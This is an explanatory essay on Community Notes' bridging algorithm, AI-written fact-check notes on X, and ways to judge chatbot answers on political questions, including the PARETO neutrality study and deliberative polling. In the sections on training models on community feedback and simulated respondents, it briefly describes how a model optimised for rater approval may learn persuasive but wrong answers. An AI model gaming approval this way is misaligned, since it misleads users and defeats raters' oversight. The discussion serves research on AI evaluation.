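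Coleman says most of the notes people see concern controversial subjects such as elections, immigration and abortion. But a note about abortion can correct a date or a number without taking a position on abortion, so Community Notes has mainly shown that opponents can agree on small factual points within a large dispute. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should be $15 also wants help with the larger dispute.

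Critics complain that some correct notes never appear. Coleman, speaking for the team, questions whether there is any point in showing a correct note that won't inform people, and he fears that a note that seems unfair to half its readers will reduce trust in all the others. Withholding such notes is reasonable when they are unrequested comments on other people's posts. It works less well for a chatbot, because someone who asks a question may be misled if the answer leaves out an unwelcome fact.

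### What X has added since 2022

X has added checks to the original formula, partly because a note could pass the threshold on early ratings, appear under a post and then vanish when later raters disliked it. According to documentation X updated in March 2025, every qualifying note waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. A second model, trained on notes that qualified at some point, predicts whether the new note will lose its status and can extend the wait to at most 180 minutes. Its inputs include how the ratings divide between the two ends and the middle of the viewpoint axis, and whether they arrived in a burst. Notes on certain topics may also wait until a model for that topic has enough ratings.

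X also runs the formula separately on different sets of ratings. According to the company, a "Core" model covers countries where the system is well established, and places where it launched recently count as "Expansion" areas. The separation makes sense because raters in Brazil or Japan may not divide along the same lines as American raters.

These additions can delay a note, but according to the March 2025 documentation, matrix factorization determines the final status "in all cases". The full system therefore works on the same principle as the two-note example, though it is much harder to follow. Few people who see a note could reconstruct why it appeared, so for most users the audit argument depends on trusting the researchers who can.

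The number of raters has also grown. The pilot began with 500 people, and X has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it now has 800,000 contributors worldwide (openparliament.ca).

### Do people trust the notes?

Distrust of fact-checkers is strongest on the right. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. A fair test of bridging is therefore whether the notes earn more trust from these people than fact-checkers do, without losing the trust of everyone else.

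The researchers ran survey experiments on Twitter users who were not taking part in Birdwatch. All respondents saw potentially misleading tweets. A control group saw only the tweets, while a second group also saw a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the notes and rated how helpful they were. The researchers used the December 2021 survey, which had 7,387 respondents, to compare algorithms, and the April 2022 survey, which had 15,935, to test the one that performed best.

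In April, 64 percent of respondents found the algorithm's selected notes helpful, including nearly 80 percent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. Agreement among raters therefore did not produce equal approval among the public. But people who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading claim. This effect did not differ significantly between the parties, so some Republicans seem to have learned from notes they didn't especially like.

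The December survey compared bridging with the old 84 percent rule. Democrats rated bridging's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. This is good evidence for bridging because the gain was largest in the group that was hardest to satisfy. The notes also seemed to inform people better, reducing agreement with the tweet by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent under the old rule. However, Twitter chose the algorithm partly because it did well in this survey, and a winning score usually includes some luck. The 26 percent reduction in the April survey is a safer estimate. It isn't far above the old rule's 22 percent, although the surveys used different notes, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

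Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but had no significant effect on how accurate they said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people accept the specific claim is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. This matters because it measures behavior rather than survey answers. However, all the researchers worked at Twitter, and the studies date from the pilot, when there were few contributors and the company had different owners.

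Helpfulness is also not quite the same as trust. An early user study in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) came closer to measuring trust by asking participants about 300 tweets and the Birdwatch notes attached to them. Participants at least somewhat agreed with 73 percent of the fact-checks, but they often differed over which ones. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, at 0.43 on a standard measure where 1 would mean that they all ranked the fact-checks in the same order.

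Later research compares notes with the labels platforms used before. Goyal and colleagues summarise it as showing that people across partisan lines trust notes more than labels written by the platform. Baxter and colleagues mention a study in which notes did better than standard misinformation flags.

This is encouraging, but notes differ from flags in both what they contain and who chooses them. A flag only marks a post as false or disputed, while a note explains what is wrong and links to a source. People may trust notes because of the explanation and not because a politically mixed crowd chose them. Coleman's own account suggests that the explanation matters a lot, because people across the political spectrum liked the specific detail and the sources even in early mock-ups, made before any crowd or algorithm existed. To separate the two effects, a study would need to show people the same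 text and tell some of them that it came from professional fact-checkers and others that political opponents had agreed on it.

If people trust notes mainly for their explanations, a chatbot developer could win much of the same trust by having the model give its reasons and sources, and could leave the choice of sources to expert bodies. If people care more about who approved the text, the developer would need approval from both political sides.

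### Adoption by other platforms

By April 2026 YouTube, TikTok and Meta had launched programmes in the style of Community Notes, according to Goyal and colleagues. Meta's is the most consequential because it replaced professional fact-checkers. *Fact-checking or Community Notes?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, quotes the reason Mark Zuckerberg gave in January 2025: "We've seen this approach work on X." The following month Elon Musk, X's owner, complained that governments and legacy media were increasingly gaming the notes on X.

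As of September 9, 2026, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the feature was fully live only in the United States. The company had begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta says it will start publishing notes there and move away from fact-checkers only when it is confident that the system works. Elsewhere, the fact-checking programme continues unchanged.

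The rules resemble X's, including the bridging requirement. A contributor's ratings start to count after the first ten, and every note must link to a source. A note doesn't reduce how widely a post can spread. The post's author can't remove the note but can ask for different contributors to review it.

It is unclear what the viewpoint axis would measure if Community Notes expanded to countries with very different politics. The Oversight Board listed factors for Meta to consider in each country, including safeguards where governments are repressive. Meta's test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, where the main division may be between supporters and opponents of the government, and opponents may be afraid to rate notes even anonymously.

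Other platforms have copied the bridging rule more readily than the openness of Community Notes. According to a public comment that the Oversight Board (2025) received in December 2025, neither Meta nor TikTok had published its algorithm or given the public access to notes and ratings. Meta promises transparency on its page but says it is still working out how to share the information. Until it does, its users cannot check whether opponents agreed on a note.

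## Judging AI answers by approval from both sides

The Community Notes algorithm needs only a text and ratings from people who usually disagree, so it can score machine-written notes as easily as human-written ones. A developer could use such scores to compare AI answers, or to train a model to write answers that people on both sides accept. X has gone furthest in applying this approach to notes, and researchers have since applied a similar test to chatbot answers on political questions.

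### Training a model on ratings from both sides

Post-training usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which replies a small group of raters will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed an alternative called "reinforcement learning from community feedback" in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Their reward model would predict how several different kinds of user would rate a draft note. A program would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, which would serve as the reward.

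Suppose the overall mean is 0.4 and the reward model predicts that a draft will average 1.0 from one side and 0.2 from the other. In the simplified formula from the two-note example, the intercept is the average of the two sides minus the overall mean, so this draft scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A draft predicted to get 0.7 from both sides scores 0.3, so training would push the model towards writing drafts like the second one. The method's name can mislead because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on scientific citations, which don't measure agreement between political opponents.

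Under the proposal, people would still rate every finished note, and their ratings alone would decide whether it appears. But Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to win approval may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, since raters judge how helpful a note seems and can miss its errors. The model may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest an extra reward for notes that try a new style or line of research, which might make notes less bland but would do little to reduce errors. To help raters catch errors, they suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note in front of them.

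### What X has built since

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. Outsiders can run such writers. X labels their notes as AI-generated, and human contributors rate these notes as they do any others. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that passed the bridging test.

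Past ratings influence this writer's notes at several stages. One of the two models that draft them is CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model further trained on Community Notes data. Each model drafts up to three notes, and a small classifier trained on earlier ratings picks the best draft from each model. After publication, another model monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. The 2025 proposal was to use predicted approval to shape how a model writes, and this writer also uses it to select which drafts to publish.

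X limits how many notes an AI writer can write each day based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A 10 percent hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 10.4 percent helpful and 9.0 percent unhelpful, a hit rate of about 1.4 percent, so an AI writer must do far better than the average volunteer to write many notes. This limit helps explain how the Community Writer produced more than half of the successful notes while using only 22 percent of the ratings.

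These figures come from the company that built the system, and they measure approval rather than accuracy. Competitors may find the method hard to copy because X forbids using its programming interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model. They would probably have to collect their own ratings.

Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes, and objected that "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" was taking over a system meant to empower ordinary users. Coleman replied that people clearly value the AI notes. Both can be right, because raters decide which notes appear, while bot operators strongly influence which posts and languages get notes at all.

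In February 2026 X began testing a closer form of cooperation, Collaborative Notes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, Grok drafts a note when a contributor requests one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. Mashdigi reports that Coleman also sees the process as a way to make the model smarter. Social Media Today worried about using Grok as the writer, since Elon Musk has said he worked to make it "less woke". Raters from both sides should catch an obvious slant, but a point Grok leaves out of the draft will stay out unless somebody thinks to suggest it.

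De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes up to May 5, 2026, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The system was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact, added context or criticised a source, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about whether a post needed a note. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes still passed the bridging test less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone.

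The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. De and colleagues counted 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 per version, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to pass. The notes may still have been useful, since they mostly covered posts that had no other kind of note. A chatbot would face a far worse shortage because it writes a new answer for every user, and people could rate only a tiny fraction of those answers.

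### A field trial of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal, ran an independent AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors to compare the AI's 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 notes that people wrote on about half of those posts.

The writer first used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one of at most 280 characters. It produced no note for about 29 percent of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for about 7 percent because evidence was lacking. Li and Bakker instructed the writer to aim for notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and filtered the results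 with X's classifier. They did not train the models on ratings.

They then divided raters into three groups by their positions on the viewpoint axis and calculated the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average. However, only 13.1 percent of the AI notes appeared under posts, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. A note with fewer ratings has less data to overcome the formula's penalty on intercepts. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9 percent of the AI notes and 27.0 percent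 of the human notes appeared.

The AI notes' advantage appears smaller in direct comparisons than in the table. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71 percent of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54 percent of the rest. Li and Bakker also recalculated the intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. By X's scores, which still include the timing penalty, the AI note scored higher in 52 percent of pairs, but in only 46 percent when each post counted equally. AI notes were probably about as good as human notes at winning approval from both sides, and possibly a little better.

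The AI notes won that approval while citing established media. They cited Reuters almost five times as often as human notes did, while people more often linked to posts on X. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased or argumentative. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The trial tested only one AI writer with a particular set of instructions, and it measured how raters received the notes, not whether each note was true.

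The table also shows a problem with defining fairness by approval. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters both liked the AI notes better than the human notes, but the gap between the two groups was 6.4 points for the AI notes and only 0.6 points for the human notes. If fairness means equal approval, the human notes were fairer, even though choosing them would leave both sides less satisfied.

### Defining maximum equal approval

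Stray and colleagues define political neutrality in a way that resolves this problem. They first rule out any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other, and then pick the most even of the remaining answers.

Let x be a user's question and y a possible answer. Let s1(x, y) and s2(x, y) be the average approval that the two sides of the issue give the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer y′ dominates y if

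s1(x, y′) ≥ s1(x, y) and s2(x, y′) ≥ s2(x, y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The Pareto frontier, P(x), is the set of answers that no other answer dominates. Moving from one answer on the frontier to another can raise one side's approval only by lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is then

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s1(x, y) − s2(x, y)|.

Both steps are necessary. Without the frontier, an answer that each side rated 0.1 would count as perfectly neutral. Propaganda could qualify without the second step, because an answer that delights one side may be impossible to improve for that side. By this definition, the AI notes in the field trial beat the human notes because their average ratings were higher on both the left and the right.

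Only one answer on the frontier can have exactly equal approval from both sides. If one answer got 0.60 from both sides and another got 0.70 from both, the second would dominate the first. Stray and colleagues expect such an answer to exist for most questions, because small changes of wording should shift approval in small steps and leave no large gaps in the frontier. When it exists, minimising the difference between the sides, minimising the ratio and maximising the approval of the less satisfied side all lead to the same answer.

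A real test covers only a handful of answers, so insisting on equal approval can greatly reduce one side's approval for little gain to the other. Suppose the only two candidates score 0.60 and 0.60, and 0.80 and 0.59. Neither dominates the other, so the definition picks the first, which lowers one side's approval by 0.20 to raise the other's by 0.01. Community Notes allows more imbalance. In the simplified formula, a note that averages 1.0 and 0.5 gets an intercept of 0.35 and beats a note that averages 0.7 from both sides, which gets 0.30. Maximum equal approval would choose the second note.

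Stray and colleagues justify the emphasis on equality with an idea from conflict mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides willing to trust the same mediator. They think society needs some AI systems that most people use and trust, but not that every system has to be neutral in this sense. Giving each side the same weight sets aside differences in power between them. The researchers discuss this objection and mostly reject it.

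The definition also sets a higher standard for a chatbot than a test for slant does. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer may have no slant, but it would probably win little approval from either side. Another approach scores an answer by how many of the views in mainstream debate it includes, so adding a view never lowers the score. Under maximum equal approval, an extra view counts against the answer if it makes the text too long to read or loses more approval than it gains.

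### How the PARETO study worked

To test the definition, the researchers built a dataset, PARETO, from 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they searched past polls for the question that best captured the main disagreement. On guns, they considered three common wordings and settled on a choice between stricter gun control and broad Second Amendment rights, similar to a question that had appeared in 39 surveys since 1993.

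The researchers also collected ten questions per issue, almost all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were strongly in favour of the policy, two mildly in favour, two neutral, two mildly against and two strongly against. Some are worded much less politely than poll questions. One pro-deportation question is whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour who slammed his door while speaking Spanish.

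Each of the 200 questions had eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer condensed the two arguments into paragraphs of equal length between a short introduction and conclusion. The researchers put the supporters' paragraph first in half of the balanced answers and second in the other half.

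The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each saw four randomly chosen issues. For each issue they gave their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Others were about whether the answer was fair, whether it included their view and whether they could trust the AI. This produced 208,152 ratings. Results for the different statements were similar, so the findings don't depend much on the word "approve".

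Stray and colleagues scored "strongly disagree" as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, the midpoint as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was closer to "agree" than to the midpoint, not that 68 percent of people approved.

### Which answers won

The table gives average approval across all 20 issues. The last two columns show how often each kind of answer was on an issue's frontier and how often it was the maximum equal approval answer among the eight.

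| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
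| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

On average scores, the balanced answer dominates Grok's and Gemini's defaults. Grok's default is as even, with a gap of 0.01, but scores 0.08 lower with each side. Gemini's ties with the balanced answer among liberals and scores lower among conservatives. Claude's default dominates Llama's in the same way. Five answers remain on the frontier: the two one-sided arguments, with gaps of 0.26 and 0.28, GPT's default (0.12), Claude's default (0.06) and the balanced answer (0.01). The balanced answer wins because it has the smallest gap.

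The balanced answer won this comparison on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT's and Gemini's default answers won on three each, and Claude's won on two. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both.

GPT wrote both a default and a balanced answer to every question, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of balance. With the balanced answers, conservative approval rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while liberal approval fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Claude had less to gain because conservative approval of its default answers was already within 0.04 of that for the balanced answers, and liberal approval was slightly higher.

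Four of the five defaults got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and GPT's leaned the most. A general distrust of AI among conservatives is unlikely to explain this, because they approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did. Grok's average gap is small partly because its leans cancel out. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Most of the defaults also leaned conservative on vouchers and hate speech, so one overall score for a model's politics can hide a lot of variation between issues.

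Participants approved less of answers to emotionally or politically charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, especially when the answers were defaults. Many earlier tests of political bias used carefully neutral survey questions, so they may have overstated how well chatbots handle the questions people actually ask.

The test conditions were artificial in other ways. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, removed most formatting and kept the answers short. Participants judged replies to a stranger's question, often one they would never have asked. GPT wrote all the balanced answers, so the results don't show how well the other models would do with the same instructions.

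### What balance costs

Readers approved of a balanced answer less than one that argued for their own side. Conservatives gave the conservative argument an average of 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, while liberals gave the liberal argument 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69, a drop of about 8 percent for each group. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 percent. People seem able to recognise a fair answer even when they would have enjoyed a partisan one more.

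Participants who approved of an answer were more likely to say they would use the AI again, which is encouraging for developers who fear that partisans would leave a balanced chatbot for one that flatters them. But participants were only stating an intention after reading a single reply, and a small preference for agreeable answers could matter more over months of use.

The losses were much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, since both sides always got a paragraph of the same length. They may be right, but paragraphs of the same length can still differ in strength, and GPT may have condensed one side's case less well. The researchers also mention weak arguments as a reason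 a balanced format might not win balanced approval.

Some participants rejected balance itself. One wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Among people who strongly disliked an answer, 10 percent of those who had read a balanced answer complained of false balance, compared with 6 percent of those who had read a default answer. However, people strongly disliked only 4 percent of balanced answers and 7 percent of default answers. Multiplying these figures gives about 4 such complaints per 1,000 ratings for each type of answer, so the balanced format doesn't seem to have produced more of them overall.

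A less obvious drawback appears in the comments from people who liked the answers. They praised balanced answers for presenting both sides more than twice as often as they did defaults. But only 13 percent mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 24 percent for defaults, and only 3 percent mentioned evidence, compared with 10 percent. A language model sorted these comments, so small differences mean little. Still, a 150-word answer with an introduction, two arguments and a conclusion has little room for evidence.

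### Why the sides depend on the issue

Stray and colleagues divided participants by their position on each issue, not by party or ideology. A conservative who approves of labour unions counted as a supporter in the test on unions. The researchers added the labels in the table later, marking one position on each issue as the more conservative so that they could average the results.

Their data support this choice. The researchers analyzed participants' positions with principal component analysis, which finds the main lines along which people's answers vary. The first line ran from left to right, but the second accounted for almost as much variation. Opinions on unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the left-right line, and most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Each person answered only four of the 20 questions, so the analysis had many missing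 answers, but the finding that most people gave mixed answers does not depend on it.

The single axis in Community Notes can predict ratings of short factual notes well enough, as Wojcik and colleagues found, even if it describes people's policy opinions poorly. Dividing people by issue also avoids assuming American politics, so a chatbot developer in Brazil or India could measure approval on both sides of a local dispute without first deciding who counts as liberal. However, someone still has to choose the question that divides the sides, and it is harder to decide which positions deserve to count as sides when there are more than two.

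Researchers can't survey thousands of people about every possible question, so a chatbot that aimed for maximum equal approval would have to generalise from the questions they had tested. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents, checking them against the PARETO data and using them to judge new answers automatically. This is similar to the reward model that Li and colleagues proposed for notes, and has the same risk that a model will learn to produce answers that score well with simulated respondents but that real people wouldn't endorse.

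### Questions of fact

The study excluded purely factual questions by design, so developers can't use its results to decide whether an AI should give two sides of a question that has a known answer.

Facts still came up, as in the question about a $15 minimum wage, but none of the seven statements was about the answer's accuracy, and participants did not have to check anything. Both sides could have approved an answer containing a mistake that neither noticed. Stray and colleagues expect approval to favour factual answers, because people will object when the other side's argument misleads them, but they leave testing this to future research.

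## The case for deliberative polling

The people who rated chatbot answers for the PARETO study gave their first reactions. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that first reactions are a good guide to what the public wants. His argument, applied to chatbots, implies that a chatbot's default answers should follow what a representative sample of the public would think after informed discussion.

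### What the public would think

According to Participedia, Fishkin first proposed deliberative polling in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1988, as a response to rational ignorance. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, adds that people who do follow politics mostly listen to the side they already favour, which makes them easy to manipulate. Referendums and ordinary polls count everyone equally, but many people have thought very little about the opinions they give. Legislators could deliberate on the public's behalf, but party discipline gives them few chances.

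Fishkin takes his solution from ancient Athens. After a disastrous war with Sparta, the Athenians no longer let their Assembly make laws by itself. A panel of citizens chosen by lot spent a day hearing the arguments for and against each proposed law, and the law took effect only if most of the panel approved.

The same method can work for a country of millions because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. For n people and a result near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about

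1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

With 400 people this comes to 4.9 percentage points, whether they represent a city or the whole of Germany.

The case for deliberative polling depends on what Fishkin calls the "hypothetical inference", that the whole population would reach the sample's conclusions if it could consider the issue under good conditions. He admits that this is the method's weak point as well as its merit. The inference fails if the sample is unrepresentative or the information is slanted. Even if it holds, a default based on it might favour a view that most users reject, since they haven't deliberated. Bridging avoids this problem because it uses the opinions people already have.

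### The procedure and the experts in it

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the standard procedure. Researchers interview a random sample of people about an issue and invite them to discuss it, usually over a weekend. Those who accept receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.

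At the event, organizers randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators encourage quiet participants to speak, keep others from dominating, and make sure the group covers all the major arguments. The groups also write questions for a panel of policy experts and policymakers with differing views. At the end, participants answer the original survey again. Many polls include a control group that takes both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

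Experts therefore keep a good deal of influence. They help decide what the briefing treats as settled fact, and they answer participants' questions. The briefing covers proposals that are prominent in "elite-level discussions", so an idea that has never gained support among politicians and policy experts may not reach the participants. But the experts don't vote, so on the minimum wage, economists would explain the likely effects and participants would weigh them. For questions that mix fact and value, this division of labour is more attractive than leaving the whole answer to economists or to people who have never looked at the evidence.

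Participants seem to learn. Before a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, 16 percent of participants knew how the proposal would let a prime minister remove the president, and afterwards 73 percent did. Support for the republic rose by 16 percent. Across their polls, Fishkin and Luskin found significant net changes in opinion on well over half of the policy questions, and found that the people who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the change.

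They take this as a sign that information drives the changes, and it probably is. But a slanted briefing could produce the same pattern, because those who studied it most closely would absorb the most slant. The case for deliberative polling therefore depends heavily on the advisory board.

### Group pressure

According to Fishkin and Luskin, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that discussion tends to enlarge whatever majority a group starts with and make its opinions more extreme, regardless of who has the better arguments. If he is right, the results of a deliberative poll may reflect group pressure rather than considered judgment.

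Fishkin and Luskin reply that only about half of their small groups polarised in this way. That is roughly what one would expect if a group's starting majority had no consistent effect on which way the group moved. They add that random assignment puts people with different views in the same group, while moderators and briefings ensure that each group hears both sides.

This is a good reply, though it comes from the people who created the method and applies only to discussions with these safeguards. Sunstein could still be right about an online forum where like-minded people talk without a moderator, so an AI developer can't just collect opinions from such a forum and treat them as the results of deliberation.

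### The Meta and Stanford forum

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll about chatbots with the Behavioral Insights Team and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Each country's participants deliberated separately, in their own language. Another 1,108 people served as a control group.

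The participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should offer romantic relationships and remember past conversations. An advisory committee vetted the briefings and provided many of the experts. The groups met by video, and software replaced the moderator, managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had stayed silent and intervening when someone was uncivil.

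The sampling fell short of Fishkin and Luskin's own standard. They insist on random samples, but the polling firm YouGov recruited from panels that people had chosen to join, and fewer than one in ten of those it first interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as curiosity about AI, so Chang and colleagues are too confident when they say that the results apply to each country's general population.

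### Did deliberators choose expert sources?

Three proposals concerned the sources chatbots should use. The table gives the percentage of participants who approved of each before and after deliberating.

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only cite peer-reviewed scientific information, or discussions in major press outlets" | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
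| draw "primarily from globally recognized authoritative sources (e.g. WHO)" | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
| draw primarily from "the user's national organizations" | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |

Participants accepted expert sources. After deliberation, at least 65 percent in every country approved of each of the two expert proposals. Support for national organizations rose the most in Germany, Spain and the United States, but still ended below support for both expert proposals there.

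However, participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them. In Brazil, 77 percent wanted chatbots to draw primarily on global authorities and 69 percent wanted them to draw primarily on national organizations. These figures add up to 146 percent, so at least 46 percent must have approved of both, although a chatbot can't draw primarily on both. The first proposal also combines scientific journals with major newspapers, so someone who trusts only the journals has no clear way to answer.

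Seven more proposals concerned perspectives. The first six were about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on when it explains the tradeoffs on a topic, and the last was about what it should cite.

| Whose perspectives | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organizations, even if this conflicts with local or national perspectives | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
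| The user's national organizations, whatever their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| The user's national organizations, except for perspectives that violate human rights or marginalize some groups | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
| The user's local organizations, whatever their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups | 45.8 → 45.9 | 24.9 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 40.5 |
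| The user's local organizations, except for perspectives that violate human rights or marginalize some groups | 58.3 → 56.7 | 57.1 → 68.0 | 54.5 → 64.2 | 50.2 → 63.3 |
| The country where the chatbot's makers created it | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Local media and national organizations' guidance, "even if it contradicts the chatbot maker's values" | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

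Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared less about whether an organization was local, national or international than about whether it respected human rights and marginalized groups. In Germany, support for national organizations after deliberation was 70.4 percent with this condition and 30.0 percent without it. Participants also wanted local media and national guidance to count even when they conflicted with the developer's own values, which would limit the developer's authority.

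The deliberators wanted both expert sources and broader ones, but the broader ones were mostly national or local. National health agencies and established local newspapers are expert bodies too. None of these ten proposals would have based answers on agreement between political opponents or on the judgments of a citizens' panel. The forum is good evidence that people accept expert sources after discussing them, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer them to the alternatives.

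### How much deliberation changed

The control group makes the changes look smaller. On a scale from 0 to 10, Chang and colleagues calculated the effect of taking part as

(participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

For the American ratings of peer-reviewed and major press sources, the effect was (6.76 − 6.41) − (6.76 − 6.96), or about 0.55. This is statistically significant, but part of it comes from a fall in the control group's ratings, and the two groups finished with the same average. For German ratings of national organizations, the effect was about 1.01, and slightly more than half of it comes from a fall in the control group's ratings.

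These were the only significant effects among the 12 results on sources, which cover three proposals in four countries. Five of the 28 results on perspectives were significant. Most of the support for expert sources therefore existed before anyone deliberated, and an ordinary survey would have given a developer much the same guidance for far less money.

Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions still matter, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but a developer has to hold the deliberation to learn which opinions people would keep.

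### Who chooses the questions

Sponsors can influence a poll without interfering in the discussion, since they may choose the topic. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, writes that the findings "can help plan for future work", which does not commit the company to any action.

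As a safeguard, Fishkin (2018) describes an advisory committee with differing views that prepares both the agenda and the briefings. This is a strong safeguard if the committee can add questions the sponsor would rather avoid. Chang and colleagues credit the committee at the Meta forum only with vetting the briefings and providing experts, which is a narrower role.

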